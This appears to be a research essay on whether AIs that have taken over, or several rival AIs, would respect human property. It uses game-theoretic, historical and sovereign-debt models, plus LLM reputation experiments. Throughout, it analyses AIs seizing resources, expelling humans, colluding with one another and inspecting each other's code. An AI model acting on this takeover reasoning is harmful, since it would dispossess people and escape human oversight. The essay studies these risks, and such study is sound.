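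The hidden-judge example shows how the size of the human share affects the AI's choice. In the table, the penalty is always 20% of all resources. The net chance is the probability of a judge who punishes taking minus the probability of one who imposes the same penalty for sparing people.

| What the AI would gain by taking, as a share of all resources | Net chance above which it holds back |
|---|---|
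| 30% | No chance is high enough |
| 10% | 1 in 2 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 200 |
| 0.000000045% (Earth's sunlight) | About 1 in 440 million |

When the share is tiny, even a very slight suspicion is enough to make the AI hold back. But an equally slight suspicion in the other direction would be a reason not to spare people, so a small share does not determine whether the AI will spare them. An AI might also sensibly ignore a chance of one in 440 million, and philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should act on probabilities that low.

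Keeping Earth habitable could also slow the AI's expansion into space. Christiano guesses that the delay would be about a month rather than a year. A dominant AI could accept this delay more easily than an AI in a race. Christiano thinks the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover is a conflict between powerful AIs, since a lead of a few days could then decide which AI gets most of the resources.

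These arguments apply best to an AI that has spread far beyond Earth. When an AI first becomes dominant, people may still own most of the world's land, power stations and chips, and the AI may need them to expand. People's share of its potential resources would then be closer to the top of the table, where even certainty about the judge may not be enough incentive to respect what they hold.

The AI could also take nearly everything at the start and later leave a gap in its solar collectors to let sunlight reach Earth. A judge who cared only about human survival would not object. For people to keep what they own, the judge would also have to care about property and object to the first seizure, when taking property was most valuable to the AI.

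## Among several powerful AIs, would fear of being next protect humans?

If several AIs that can hurt one another join forces to take what people own, one of them may be the next victim, a danger that a dominant AI doesn't face. Assadi thinks fear of this would protect people even after their work has lost all its value, so his argument doesn't depend on gains from trade, as Salib and Goldstein's does.

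### From Alaska to a world of AIs

The argument starts with the benefits of secure property. Owners can plan because they know who may use what, and they work and invest because they expect to keep the results. AIs that do business with one another will want these benefits too. Seizing what people own would set a precedent that puts the AIs' own property at risk. Each AI therefore has to weigh its share of what is seized against the risk to its other property and the loss of trade with AIs that stop investing. If the expected losses are larger, the AIs leave people's property alone.

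Assadi calls secure property a focal point, an arrangement people keep to because they expect others to. It doesn't require owners to like one another or share values. He argues that humans have no strong instinct for it. Hunter-gatherers generally expect a skilled hunter to share his kill. If he refuses, the group mocks and shuns him, and may eventually murder him. If modern property depends more on expectations than on feelings, machines without human feelings could respect it too.

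Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war if Alaska resisted. Assadi accepts that Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks the main reason they don't seize this property is that nobody's property would seem safe afterwards. This is plausible because American households own well over $150 trillion, so the seizure would be a net loss if it lowered the value of everything else by even 0.7%.

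But someone in Ohio can easily imagine being in an Alaskan's position. Filan doubts that this carries over to AIs. An AI that does all the useful work may see little resemblance between itself and a person who does none.

Assadi uses War Communism, the Bolsheviks' policy from 1918 to 1921, to show what happens when property becomes insecure. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took grain from peasants and tried to eliminate private trade. Assadi told Filan that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the populations of Moscow and what is now St Petersburg by almost 60%. The policy can't explain all of this, because Russia was also fighting a civil war, and such figures usually start from 1913, before the First World War.

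A bigger problem is that the Bolsheviks took from people who were producing things. In the future Assadi describes, people live off rents and dividends, so they have no work to stop doing.

Japan's land reform after the Second World War is a closer comparison. Under American occupation, the government made landlords sell most of their rented farmland at fixed prices and resold it to the tenants. Inflation soon made the landlords' payments almost worthless. Other owners kept investing, and the economy grew rapidly for two decades. This was much milder than what people fear from AIs, because the landlords kept their lives and homes, and an outside power guaranteed that the taking would stop there. Still, the government took property from people who mainly collected rent, and most other owners didn't conclude that they were next.

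Robin Hanson made a similar argument before Assadi. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, published a day after his *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he explained why robots might follow the same law with people as among themselves. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but then blond people might be next week's victims. Likewise, everyone else could rob or kill retirees to avoid supporting them. This would be hard to organise, but once people had done it, doing the same to another small group would be easier, so everyone would have more to fear.

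Hanson adds that the victims would have to own enough to be worth robbing. Victims with friends and trading partners everywhere would also be harder to rob, because they would hear of the plan early and could suggest other victims. He concedes that violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he wants machine minds to live, work and borrow alongside people, and in *Chalmers Reply #2* he recommends making the distinction between "them" and "us" less prominent.

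### Could the AIs take only from the useless?

Filan objects that AIs could take only from those who do no useful work. Owners who do useful work would then have no reason to worry.

Assadi replied by imagining people living alongside three kinds of AI, called A, B and C in order of increasing capability. All three have work at first, but the A AIs will probably become useless one day while still owning whatever they have saved. If the AIs have already agreed that the useless lose everything, the A AIs will lose everything too. The B AIs can expect the same later, and so can the C AIs if something better replaces them. Any AI that expects to outlast its usefulness therefore has a reason to protect owners who are already useless.

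The line between those who are targeted and those who are spared may also move. The Soviet constitution of 1918 adopted the slogan that those who don't work shall not eat, yet the state took grain from peasants who worked hard. Assadi recalls Martin Niemöller, the German pastor who wrote the poem that begins "First they came". He supported Hitler at first and became a dissident only when the regime began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation.

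How much this fear deters an AI depends on when it expects to become useless and how much its own conduct affects what happens then. Suppose an AI's share of the property taken from humans would be worth 1, and it will own 20 by the time it becomes useless. If taking the property makes later AIs 10 percentage points more likely to rob it of everything, its expected loss is 2 at that time. At a discount factor of 0.9 per year, this loss outweighs the gain only if the AI expects to become useless within six years. At 0.99, the limit is 68 years.

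The 10-percentage-point figure is the most doubtful one here, because Assadi's argument works only if later AIs treat earlier ones based on how the earlier ones treated people.

This protection also depends on continued progress. Filan suggested that AIs might eventually reach a design that nobody can improve. The owners of that design would never become useless, so they could safely rob everyone who had become useless. If the generation before them foresaw this, it would expect to lose its property however it behaved, so it would have no reason to hold back either. The same reasoning would apply to each earlier generation, as in the chain-store game with a known last town. Assadi answered that even a perfect engineer could lose its work to changes in fashion or in how companies operate. Filan thinks the limit is far off, and AIs have less reason to start taking property now if nobody can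 tell when progress will end.

Upgrades could remove the fear much sooner, because an AI that expects to keep improving doesn't expect to become useless. Assadi asked why people couldn't have upgrades too. Filan thinks AIs would be easier to upgrade, since developers can examine every part of them, keep records of their training and design them to be upgraded, which evolution didn't do with human brains.

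Even AIs that will never become useless may depend on others that will. In an example Filan and Assadi discussed, the best AIs make up 60% of the workforce and weaker AIs the other 40%. If the best AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages because they expected to be robbed next. Suppose the weaker AIs earn 40 per period and ask for 5% more. The best AIs would then pay an extra 2 per period, so they would leave human property alone if it yielded less than that.

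Filan replied that the best AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same machines. Assadi thinks that some simple, repetitive jobs will always suit small, cheap AIs, so the best AIs would have to replace the ones they killed. If he is wrong, the weaker AIs have little to bargain with.

People are already in somewhat the same position as the A AIs. They may soon live alongside something more capable than they are, yet they still kill pigs for food. Filan asked why people don't spare pigs to set a better example. Assadi replied that most people have never considered this, whereas every AI will know that better AIs are coming. Filan's impression is that even among people who work on AI risk, most aren't vegetarian, though more are than in the general population. These people may doubt that AIs would copy them, but an A AI could have the same doubt.

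### Which parties can a coalition safely expel?

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed a similar fear in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). They studied which members of a group survive when no law or promise can bind them. In their model, each party has a fixed amount of power, and any coalition with more than half of the total can expel everyone else for good. The survivors share everything in proportion to their power, so each would like to share with as few others as possible. But the survivors may then turn on one another, so a party won't help expel someone if it expects to be next.

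A coalition is stable if no smaller stable coalition inside it has more than half its power. A single party is always stable, but a pair is stable only if its members are equally powerful, since otherwise the stronger one expels the weaker. Among the stable coalitions with more than half the total power, the one with the least power survives. If the whole group is the only such coalition, nobody has to leave.

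Suppose there are three AIs with powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two could expel the third, since even 3 and 4 make 7 out of 12. But the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker. The AI with 3 therefore refuses to join either of the others, and the AI with 4 refuses to join the one with 5. All three survive because the two weaker AIs are afraid of being expelled next.

The result for people depends on how much power they have.

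| Power of humans | Stable coalitions that could expel the rest | Who survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | The three AIs (12) | The three AIs |
| 1.5 | Humans, 3 and 4 (8.5); humans, 4 and 5 (10.5); the three AIs (12) | Humans and the AIs with 3 and 4 |

Fear of being next protects the three AIs from one another, but it doesn't protect humans if they have a power of 0.1. The AIs can expel the humans without worrying that one of the AIs will be next, because the three were already stable as a group.

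With a power of 1.5, humans could protect the AI with 3 if the AI with 4 turned on it, because the humans and the weaker AI would together have 4.5. The AI with 3 can therefore safely join the AI with 4 and the humans to expel the AI with 5, which loses everything. The share of the AI with 3 rises to 35%, compared with 25% if the three AIs had expelled the humans instead. Humans survive because their presence makes this profitable coalition safe for the AI with 3.

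In this example, humans need a power of at least 1, about 8% of the total, to make up the difference in power between two of the AIs. If the AIs were closer in strength, humans could survive with less. With AIs at 3.9, 4 and 4.1, a power of 0.1 would be enough, less than 1% of the total. But if the AIs were exactly equal, two of them would be a stable pair and could expel both the third AI and the humans. More power doesn't always help humans. If they had 5.5 against AIs with 3, 4 and 5, the three AIs would be the stable coalition with the least total power and would expel them.

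The model also gives little support to the idea of a property system that includes everyone. When parties differ in strength, adding one newcomer to a stable coalition always makes it unstable, because either the old members or the newcomer will have more than half the power. So if three AIs already form a stable coalition, someone will be forced out when people join.

The model leaves out several things that matter to Assadi. It assumes that expelling a party uses up no resources, that nobody stops investing afterwards, and that everyone knows exactly how strong the others are. When humans have a power of 0.1, expelling them raises each AI's share by only about 0.8%. If expelling them created even a 1% chance that an AI would later lose everything, that AI would do better to leave them alone. Slight doubts about the other AIs' strength or plans could be enough to deter it.

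But this protects people only if they own very little. In the model, each party's wealth is proportional to its power, whereas people who live off rents could own a lot and be unable to defend it. If they owned 30% of everything and the AIs divided it in proportion to what they already had, an AI would hold back only if it saw at least a 30% chance of losing everything.

### When wealth gives power

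Stolen property can make the thief stronger, but the coalition model leaves this out because its amounts are fixed. In *Pillage and property*, Jordan (2006) studied games in which any coalition can always rob a weaker one and loses nothing by doing so. In one of his cases, a coalition's power equals its total wealth.

Suppose one AI owns half of everything and two others own a quarter each. The richest could rob one of them if the other stood aside. It would then own three quarters and could rob the one that had stood aside. So the other AI sides with the victim, and together they are exactly as strong as the attacker. As in Assadi's argument, an AI protects someone else's property because it would be robbed next.

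Now suppose the three AIs own 50%, 25% and 24.9% of the wealth, and people own the remaining 0.1%. The third AI can rob the people, which leaves the AIs with a half, a quarter and a quarter. None of the AIs would then have to fear for its own property, so none has a reason to defend the people. People would be safer with an eighth of the wealth if the AIs owned a half, a quarter and an eighth. If the AI with a quarter tried to rob them, the AI with an eighth would help them, because it would be next.

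Jordan proved that every stable set, his term for a collection of allocations that represents a balance of power, contains only finitely many of the infinitely many ways to divide the wealth. A real economy would therefore seldom stay at one of them for long. If one AI's business grew faster than the others', that could upset the balance even though nobody had stolen anything.

A model with voting is closer to what Assadi has in mind. *Political Economy of Redistribution* (Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin, 2017) models a society that can redistribute wealth and in which some members have a veto. Members without a veto may still block a proposal to take from someone else, because they foresee that it would eventually hurt them. In a stable outcome, society divides into classes whose members have equal wealth and protect one another.

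This shows that fear of being next can protect property without any affection between owners. But members protect those who are similar to them, which in this model means those who own the same amount. People might benefit if they owned about as much as the weaker AIs. Assadi's argument depends on the AIs recognising a different similarity, that they will one day be as useless as people are now. An AI that expects this in a thousand years may see itself as more like the other AIs that are useful today than like people.

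### How close are the rivals today?

AIs can restrain one another only if several of them have comparable power. Developers' leading models are currently close in capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single index of what language models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

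According to The Decoder's 2026 report on Epoch AI's figures, *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. The margins can also be small. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead in 2026 with a score of 161, compared with 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro.

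These figures count models, so when a company overtakes its own best model, that also counts as a change of lead. They also measure skill at tests, which is only part of power in the coalition models. Two AIs with almost the same score could control very different amounts of computing power, money and machinery. A seven-week lead could matter much more if AIs began to improve themselves far faster than developers improve them now.

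At present, AI companies own the chips and the money, and their models own nothing they could lose. Even a close race between the companies doesn't make their models separate owners. Assadi told Filan that it doesn't yet make sense to give property rights to current AIs such as Claude 4.5 Opus. He would give those rights only to AIs whose goals stay fairly consistent across situations. A model without such goals has no savings to protect when a better one replaces it, so the obsolescence argument doesn't apply to it.

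Future AIs may have lasting goals, but the number of separate owners among them may not match the number of companies that build them. AIs from rival companies might have the same goal and so no reason to fear one another, while one company's successive models might differ enough for each to fear the next. To count the owners, people would have to know what each AI wants to keep and whether it would lose anything if another AI took control of those things.

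## Could AIs respect one another's property and still take from humans?

Several AIs might respect one another's property while agreeing that human property doesn't count. On If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two AIs settling what belongs to each of them and promising to trade for anything else they want. Neither needs to add that most of the Earth belongs to humans, who couldn't put up much of a fight. If one AI then took from humans, the other probably wouldn't consider that theft, just as nobody considers a man a thief for taking his hens' eggs.

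The comparison is incomplete because nobody ever thought that the hen owned the eggs, whereas AIs may have spent years buying land and shares from people under laws that treat people as owners. An AI's claim to a data centre, for example, may rest on having bought it from a human company. To take from humans without endangering such claims, the AIs would need a new rule, perhaps one that recognises only what AIs own on a certain date.

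Assadi accepts that his argument works only if switching to a new rule would cause AIs to lose more than they gained. He considers three rules they might switch to: property for a single superintelligence, property for those with superhuman skill at coordination, and property for AIs simply because they are AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares think human ownership would be too unstable to last. They imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and let the mice make the big decisions by running over a board with options written on it. They expect the humans in the city to take over eventually, but can't say when. However, those humans could stop mice from owning things without making their own property less secure. AIs are in the same position only if robbing humans wouldn't make AIs trust one another less.

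### What other AIs would learn from a seizure

Robbing humans costs an AI the trust of other AIs only if its reputation is general rather than partial.

Suppose an AI (the observer) is deciding whether to do business with another AI, which might respect everyone's property, take only from humans, or take from anyone it can. The observer then learns that the other AI has robbed some humans. This rules out the first possibility, so the observer divides its probability between the other two in proportion to their initial probabilities. The table shows the result for two sets of initial beliefs.

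| | Humans and AIs seem alike as owners | Humans seem a separate case |
|---|---|---|
| Respects everyone | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Takes only from humans | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Takes from anyone | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Observer's own risk before the seizure | 20% | 5% |
| Observer's own risk after the seizure | 33% | 6.25% |

In the first case, the observer's risk rises from 20% to 33% (0.2/0.6). In the second, it rises only from 5% to 6.25% (0.05/0.8). In general, the seizure multiplies the risk by 1/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the initial probability that the AI respects everyone. If the observer had never expected any AI to respect human property, *r* would be zero and it would learn nothing from the seizure. If it had thought that no AI would rob humans without also robbing AIs, it would know from the seizure that it was in danger.

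Suppose the observer gains 1 from a deal if the other AI is honest and loses 3 if it isn't. The observer should deal only if the chance of dishonesty is at most 25%. The seizure ends their business in the first case but not in the second.

The prospect of losing even a little of other AIs' trust could deter an AI from taking from humans who own little. Suppose other AIs leave goods worth 1,000 in its care every period, and would charge it 1.25 percentage points more for the extra risk if it took from humans. Taking would then cost it 12.5 per period, which is enough to protect a holding that would yield 10 per period, but not one that would yield 100.

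The calculation assumes that an AI willing to rob anyone would always rob humans when it could, but a cunning one might spare them to look trustworthy. If such AIs spared humans half the time, a seizure in the first case would leave the risk at exactly 20%. But then these AIs would lose no trust by robbing humans, so they would have no reason to spare them. If some of them do hold back, the risk after a seizure is probably between 20% and 33%.

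### Borrowers with more than one reputation

Economists have studied general and partial reputations closely in loans to foreign governments. Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, argued that a small country's reputation for repayment can't by itself sustain lending, so creditors also need direct sanctions. They assumed that a country can always save abroad at the market rate, whatever it has done in the past.

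The economists Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe gave a simple version of the argument in the Minneapolis Fed's *Quarterly Review* in 1997. Suppose a government has a project that needs 1 every second year and returns 1.5 the year after, and that the interest rate is 10%. If it borrows the 1, it repays 1.1 and keeps 0.4 each time. If it once refuses to repay, it has the full 1.5. It can put 0.91 in a foreign bank, which grows to the 1 it needs for the next round a year later. By doing this every round, it keeps 0.59 instead of 0.4 and never needs to borrow again. Greater patience wouldn't give the government a reason to repay, because defaulting leaves it better off in every round.

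Similarly, an AI that seizes a data centre no longer needs to rent one, so a bad reputation among data centre owners does it little harm.

Yet governments do borrow, and Tomz found that lenders reward those that repay. Cole and Kehoe explain this by arguing that a default can damage a government's other relationships. Suppose the government also employs a worker who produces 1.5 a year and receives a wage of 1 after doing the work. The government's profit of 0.5 a year, starting next year, is worth 5 today. If the bankers and the worker would both stop dealing with the government after either kind of breach, it would gain most by cheating both at once if it cheated at all. That would save it 2.1 and cost it 5, so it repays the bankers and pays the worker.

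The second relationship has to bring lasting benefits. Another similar loan wouldn't help, because it would double both the gain from defaulting and the loss. Cole and Kehoe (1994), in *Reputation Spillover Across Relationships With Enduring and Transient Benefits*, give the example of two countries that share an oil field and waste some of the oil if they pump too fast. Each would grab what it could of the last barrels, so neither has a reason to hold back earlier, and a threat to end their cooperation can't make either repay a debt. AIs that cooperated on a single project would have a similar problem, while those that expected to trade with one another indefinitely would have more to lose.

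But the Minneapolis Fed model also has an equilibrium in which workers ignore a default on the bankers, and then nobody lends. Similarly, if every AI expects the others to shun anyone who robs humans, only a reckless AI will do it, and the others will be right to shun it. If every AI expects the others not to mind, even AIs that are honest with one another will rob humans, so robbing humans will be little evidence of how an AI treats other AIs. The beliefs in the table are therefore partly self-fulfilling.

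Cole and Kehoe (1997), in *Models of Sovereign Debt*, show how a small doubt can produce a general reputation. They suppose that a government might be honest, meaning that it hates to break any contract. A default then proves to workers as well as bankers that the government isn't honest. Their claim that the possibility of such a government is enough to sustain lending, whatever other kinds might exist, seems too strong. Suppose workers think that some governments cheat bankers but always pay wages. After a default, workers could conclude that they have one of those governments and might keep working. In the 1994 version, Cole and Kehoe acknowledge that the spillover can disappear if people have different doubts. An AI that robs only humans is like a government that cheats only bankers, so the possibility of such AIs weakens the protection that a general reputation would give people.

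Cole and Kehoe give Peru as a real example. When Alan García became president in 1985, he limited payments on the foreign debt to 10% of exports, cancelled foreign oil companies' contracts and later nationalised one of the companies. Investors moved money out of the country faster, even though paying less to foreigners should have reduced the government's need to take from investors. In 1987 García announced a plan to nationalise the banks and insurance companies, so investors seem to have had good reason to worry. But money also flowed out of other indebted Latin American countries in the 1980s, and García had acted against investors as well as lenders.

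Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, doubt that the effects of a breach usually spread this far. They argue that when a state breaks an agreement, others revise their view of it only for other agreements that become burdensome for similar reasons and that the state values no more than the one it broke. They conclude that all but the newest states have several reputations.

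By this rule, the reason for a seizure matters as much as who the victim is. If an AI robs humans because it is short of electricity, every owner of a power station should worry, including other AIs. If it robs them because they can't retaliate, then among AIs only the weak ones need worry. If it cared little about its dealings with humans, the AIs whose trade it values most would learn little from the seizure about how it would treat them.

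An AI may also earn a good reputation for keeping agreements without making any with humans. The legal scholar Rachel Brewster points out that a state can keep every obligation it accepts and still be known as a poor global citizen because it accepts so few. Similarly, an AI that had never promised humans anything could rob them without breaking a promise.

### Property rights for some owners only

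Even if AIs need secure property rights to do business, those rights needn't cover everyone. The economic historians Stephen Haber, Armando Razo and Noel Maurer argued in a 2003 book on Mexico between 1876 and 1929 that governments there couldn't credibly promise to protect every owner, so they protected selected businesses and let powerful people share the profits. Those people would have lost income if the government had robbed the businesses, which made the government's promise believable. Investors kept putting money into the protected industries even though other owners had no such security.

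Slave-owning societies are a harsher example. Roman law protected citizens' property in detail while treating slaves as property. Free Romans could see what happened to slaves every day and still felt safe enough to build and lend. This makes it hard to argue that AIs would need to give humans property rights for their own property system to work.

The Mexican arrangement also suggests how people might gain protection. Suppose people own land worth 100 and owe AI lenders 60, secured on the land. If other AIs seize the land and ignore the debt, the lenders lose 60. The lenders therefore have a reason to defend the human owners, even if they don't think the seizure threatens their other property. But the AIs that want the land could take it and pay the lenders their 60, leaving a profit of 40.

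### Inspecting another AI instead of judging its record

Yudkowsky and Soares think that AIs may not need to judge one another by past behaviour, because they may be able to inspect each other's minds. On If Anyone Builds It, they describe research on programs that play the prisoner's dilemma once and can read each other's code before choosing. There is no later round, so neither program has a reputation to protect. One program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

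Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if their code is in different programming languages. Each searches for a proof that the other cooperates, rather than running the other's code, which would never end because each would have to run a copy of itself running the other. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that the search succeeds. Roughly, the theorem says that if you can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", you can prove the statement. Take the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If it had a proof, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By the theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, so both FairBots find it and cooperate. A program that always defects can't exploit FairBot, because FairBot will find no proof that the program cooperates.

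This kind of inspection would weaken the protection people get from reputation. An observer that could read another AI's code perfectly would know whether that AI robs only humans or robs anyone. It would learn nothing more from seeing how the AI treats humans, so an AI that was honest with other AIs could rob people without losing those AIs' trust.

Even imperfect inspection would weaken the incentive. Suppose a test clears every AI that is safe for other AIs, but also clears one in ten of those that would rob anyone. With the first set of beliefs in the table, the risk that an AI that passes would rob anyone is 2.4% before a seizure and 4.8% after it. The seizure therefore raises the risk by about two percentage points, compared with 13 without the test.

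But FairBot is a short program, and proving what a large neural network will do is much harder. A network's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Assadi says such networks are opaque even to themselves and resemble brains more than formally verifiable software. People can scan human brains too, but they still have to judge one another by their records. The observer would also have to be sure that the network it was reading was the one that would make the decisions. And an AI that opened itself to inspection might reveal its weaknesses, or how bad a bargain it would accept.

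Yudkowsky and Soares reply on If Anyone Builds It that AIs could redesign themselves to be easier to read, or jointly build another AI that they both trust. The AIs could hand power to it gradually, so that neither would risk much at once. Assadi, who calls such an AI a treaty bot, finds the idea intriguing but warns that one builder could hide a back door in it and that a less sophisticated partner might be unable to check the design. The difficulty of checking the design would exclude humans first, as Yudkowsky and Soares also say, but it might exclude weaker AIs too.

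There may be a simpler method that doesn't require understanding the network. Assadi told Filan that before starting a business with someone, he would like to simulate that person in a thousand situations to look for fraud. An AI with a copy of another AI could do this. If it saw no fraud in 1,000 independent runs, it could be about 95% confident that the rate in such situations was below 0.3%. People who had a copy could run the same test. But the test would be weak evidence about situations it didn't include, and the copy might behave well because it suspected a test.

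Reputation is therefore likely to matter most while it is still hard to tell what AIs intend. If that becomes easier, reputation could stop protecting humans even if what the AIs want hasn't changed.

### Are people to AIs as animals are to people?

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that human societies give animals no rights except those that suit human values and tastes, such as laws protecting pets. Humans didn't respect the property of dodos. Yudkowsky and Soares expect fast-thinking AIs to see people as little more than statues, and to have no more reason to include people in treaties than humans had to include dodos.

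Assadi, following the writer Katja Grace, argues instead that people don't bargain with animals because animals can't understand an offer. If they could, ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, and mosquitoes might accept artificial blood in return for leaving us alone. AIs can already talk to people, so this obstacle doesn't apply to them. But being able to negotiate only makes trade possible. It doesn't stop the stronger side from taking a holding that is worth more than the trade, as the United States did when it took land from the Cherokee, who could negotiate very well.

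Filan objected that many animals seem to understand the basic right not to be killed, and people ignore it anyway. Assadi replied that animals don't respect that right either. Wild hogs and cattle sometimes kill people, and he thinks chickens would too if they were big enough. People, by contrast, can recognise AIs' property and leave it alone in return. He accepts that AIs would have much less reason to spare people who went around destroying AIs. People would therefore have to reciprocate, and their doing so would give AIs a reason to respect human property only if AIs had something to lose when people stopped.

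Assadi's other reply is that skill at coordination comes in degrees. A man who sells ice cream on the beach may never understand Amazon's software or legal structure, but Amazon doesn't take his cart. Assadi thinks people can similarly take part in the arrangements they understand, even if AIs have more complicated ones among themselves. He adds the condition that both sides began in the same system of property rights.

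The example of Amazon and the cart shows that a large gap in sophistication doesn't automatically lead to robbery. But Amazon would gain almost nothing from taking the cart, and the police could stop it. Amazon's managers and customers are also human and might be disgusted by the theft. None of this would necessarily be true of an AI that wanted all the land along the coast and that no state could overpower.

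Filan suspects that the gap between AIs and humans might be more like the one between people and animals. Language gave humans a new way to coordinate, and he thought it would be a strange coincidence if no further leap of this kind were possible. He couldn't say what the next one would be, but suggested it might be accurate simulations of potential partners. Assadi answered that people might be upgraded, and that some AIs would miss each leap but still be useful for other work. Those AIs would fear being the next to lose their property, so the divide wouldn't simply be between humans and machines. This protection fails if only one leap is left and every AI makes it.

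### What would blur the line?

Assadi thinks people would be safer if many kinds of AI developed inside organisations that also include people. He sees no reason why AIs and humans would have to form opposing sides, since rival coalitions could each contain both.

People's stake in a company they own jointly with AIs is safer if the AIs depend on them. For example, if people provide the licences, land and local contacts while AIs do the engineering, driving out the people could ruin the AIs' share of the business. But simply owning shares in the same company gives people little protection, because a register records who owns each share, so AIs could cancel only the human-owned ones. During the First World War, the American government seized German-owned property in the United States, including Bayer's American subsidiary, which it auctioned in 1918. American shareholders had little reason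 to think that their own shares would be next.

A property rule based on ability would be harder to justify if AIs had many different levels of ability. If only the best coordinators could own property, the rule would exclude weaker AIs as well as people, so the weaker AIs would have reason to oppose it. They would not have that reason to oppose a rule that protected every AI and no human. Digital copies of human minds could complicate even that rule. Filan would count such a copy as human, but it would run on a computer and could be as easy to duplicate and inspect as an AI. AIs that did business with these copies would have to decide whether the rule protected the copies' property.

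The law may make the line between humans and AIs more obvious. If AIs can't own anything, they all share the same grievance, whatever their abilities or goals. Assadi notes that slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate massacres of free people, and that Haiti's first ruler after independence, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of the French there in 1804. Assadi therefore thinks giving AIs property rights is the most natural way to stop them from seeing humans as the opposing side.

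## Do today's AI systems act on reputation?

Reputation can restrain an AI only if the AI takes account of how others will respond to what it does. Researchers have begun to test this on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by having them play repeated games. Several models helped others only if other players would hear about it. But none of these experiments includes a strong player that can take what a weak one owns.

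### Games with and without gossip

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round games against one another and against simple scripted partners. One scripted partner cheated in the first round of a prisoner's dilemma and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. GPT-4 may have been punishing the partner, but cheating also earned it more points, because the partner never retaliated. When the experimenters told GPT-4 beforehand that its partner would cheat only once, it cheated in every round. When they told it that the partner sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again in the third round.

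These games have only two players, so they can't show whether a model behaves better when third parties will hear how it behaved. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested this with nine agents who met in pairs, never the same pair twice. At each meeting, one agent could give up 1 point so that the other gained 5. The giver then became the receiver at its next meeting. In some runs, the receiver posted a message about the giver for everyone to read, while in others nobody else learned what had happened. The instructions said either that the game would last exactly 36 rounds or that it would continue indefinitely, though it always stopped after 36.

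If everyone refuses to help an agent with a bad record, an agent that gives loses 1 point now and gains 5 at the next meeting. Giving is therefore worthwhile at any discount factor of at least 1/5, and the experiment used 0.99. If nobody hears about a refusal, or if everyone reasons backward from a known last round, self-interested agents never give.

The table shows how often agents gave, averaged over five runs.

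| Model | No known end, no gossip | No known end, gossip | Known end, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |

The first five rows fit the theory well. Gossip raised giving from zero to between 69% and 100%, but giving fell back almost to zero when the game had a known end. But GPT-4o mini nearly always gave when there was gossip, even if the game had a known end.

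Zhu and colleagues class the first four models as reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and the rest as chat models. They conclude that reasoning models follow incentives more closely, while chat models often cooperate when it isn't in their interest. But DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved much the same with reasoning switched off, so in this game most of the difference comes from two chat models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick.

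In a second game, both agents chose at the same time whether to help. DeepSeek-V3.1 cooperated 100% of the time with reasoning on and 68% with it off. Llama 4 Maverick cooperated only 17% of the time, although gossip made cooperation worthwhile in both games. So a model that responds to reputation in one game may not do so in a similar one.

The results from games with a known end are also less informative than they look. In the chain-store models, slight doubt about the other players can sustain a reputation until near the end. But each agent in the first game had only four turns as giver, which left little time to build a reputation.

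Some of the gossip was false. One Gemini agent praised another for cooperating when the other had refused, and a Qwen3 agent condemned an agent that had given. Zhu and colleagues also added two agents that always refused to give, praised each other and spread lies about the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than these two. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) says that people in similar experiments also act on second-hand reports, even unreliable ones.

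When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a bare 0 or 1 and didn't say which was good, cooperation fell sharply. Even when they did say, several models cooperated less than with full messages. Unlike a single digit, a message can explain why an agent refused to help. Zhu and colleagues overlook this in their proof that gossip can sustain cooperation. In the strategy they describe, agents report every refusal as a breach, so an agent that refuses to help a known cheat gets a bad record too and would do better to help. The strategy needs reports that distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones.

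The instructions supplied much of the reasoning for the models. They described each agent as self-interested and far-sighted, and said that everyone would be able to read the message about it and might act on it. The experiment therefore shows that some models can work out what a reputation is worth once their instructions point to it, but not that they would consider it unprompted while busy with another task.

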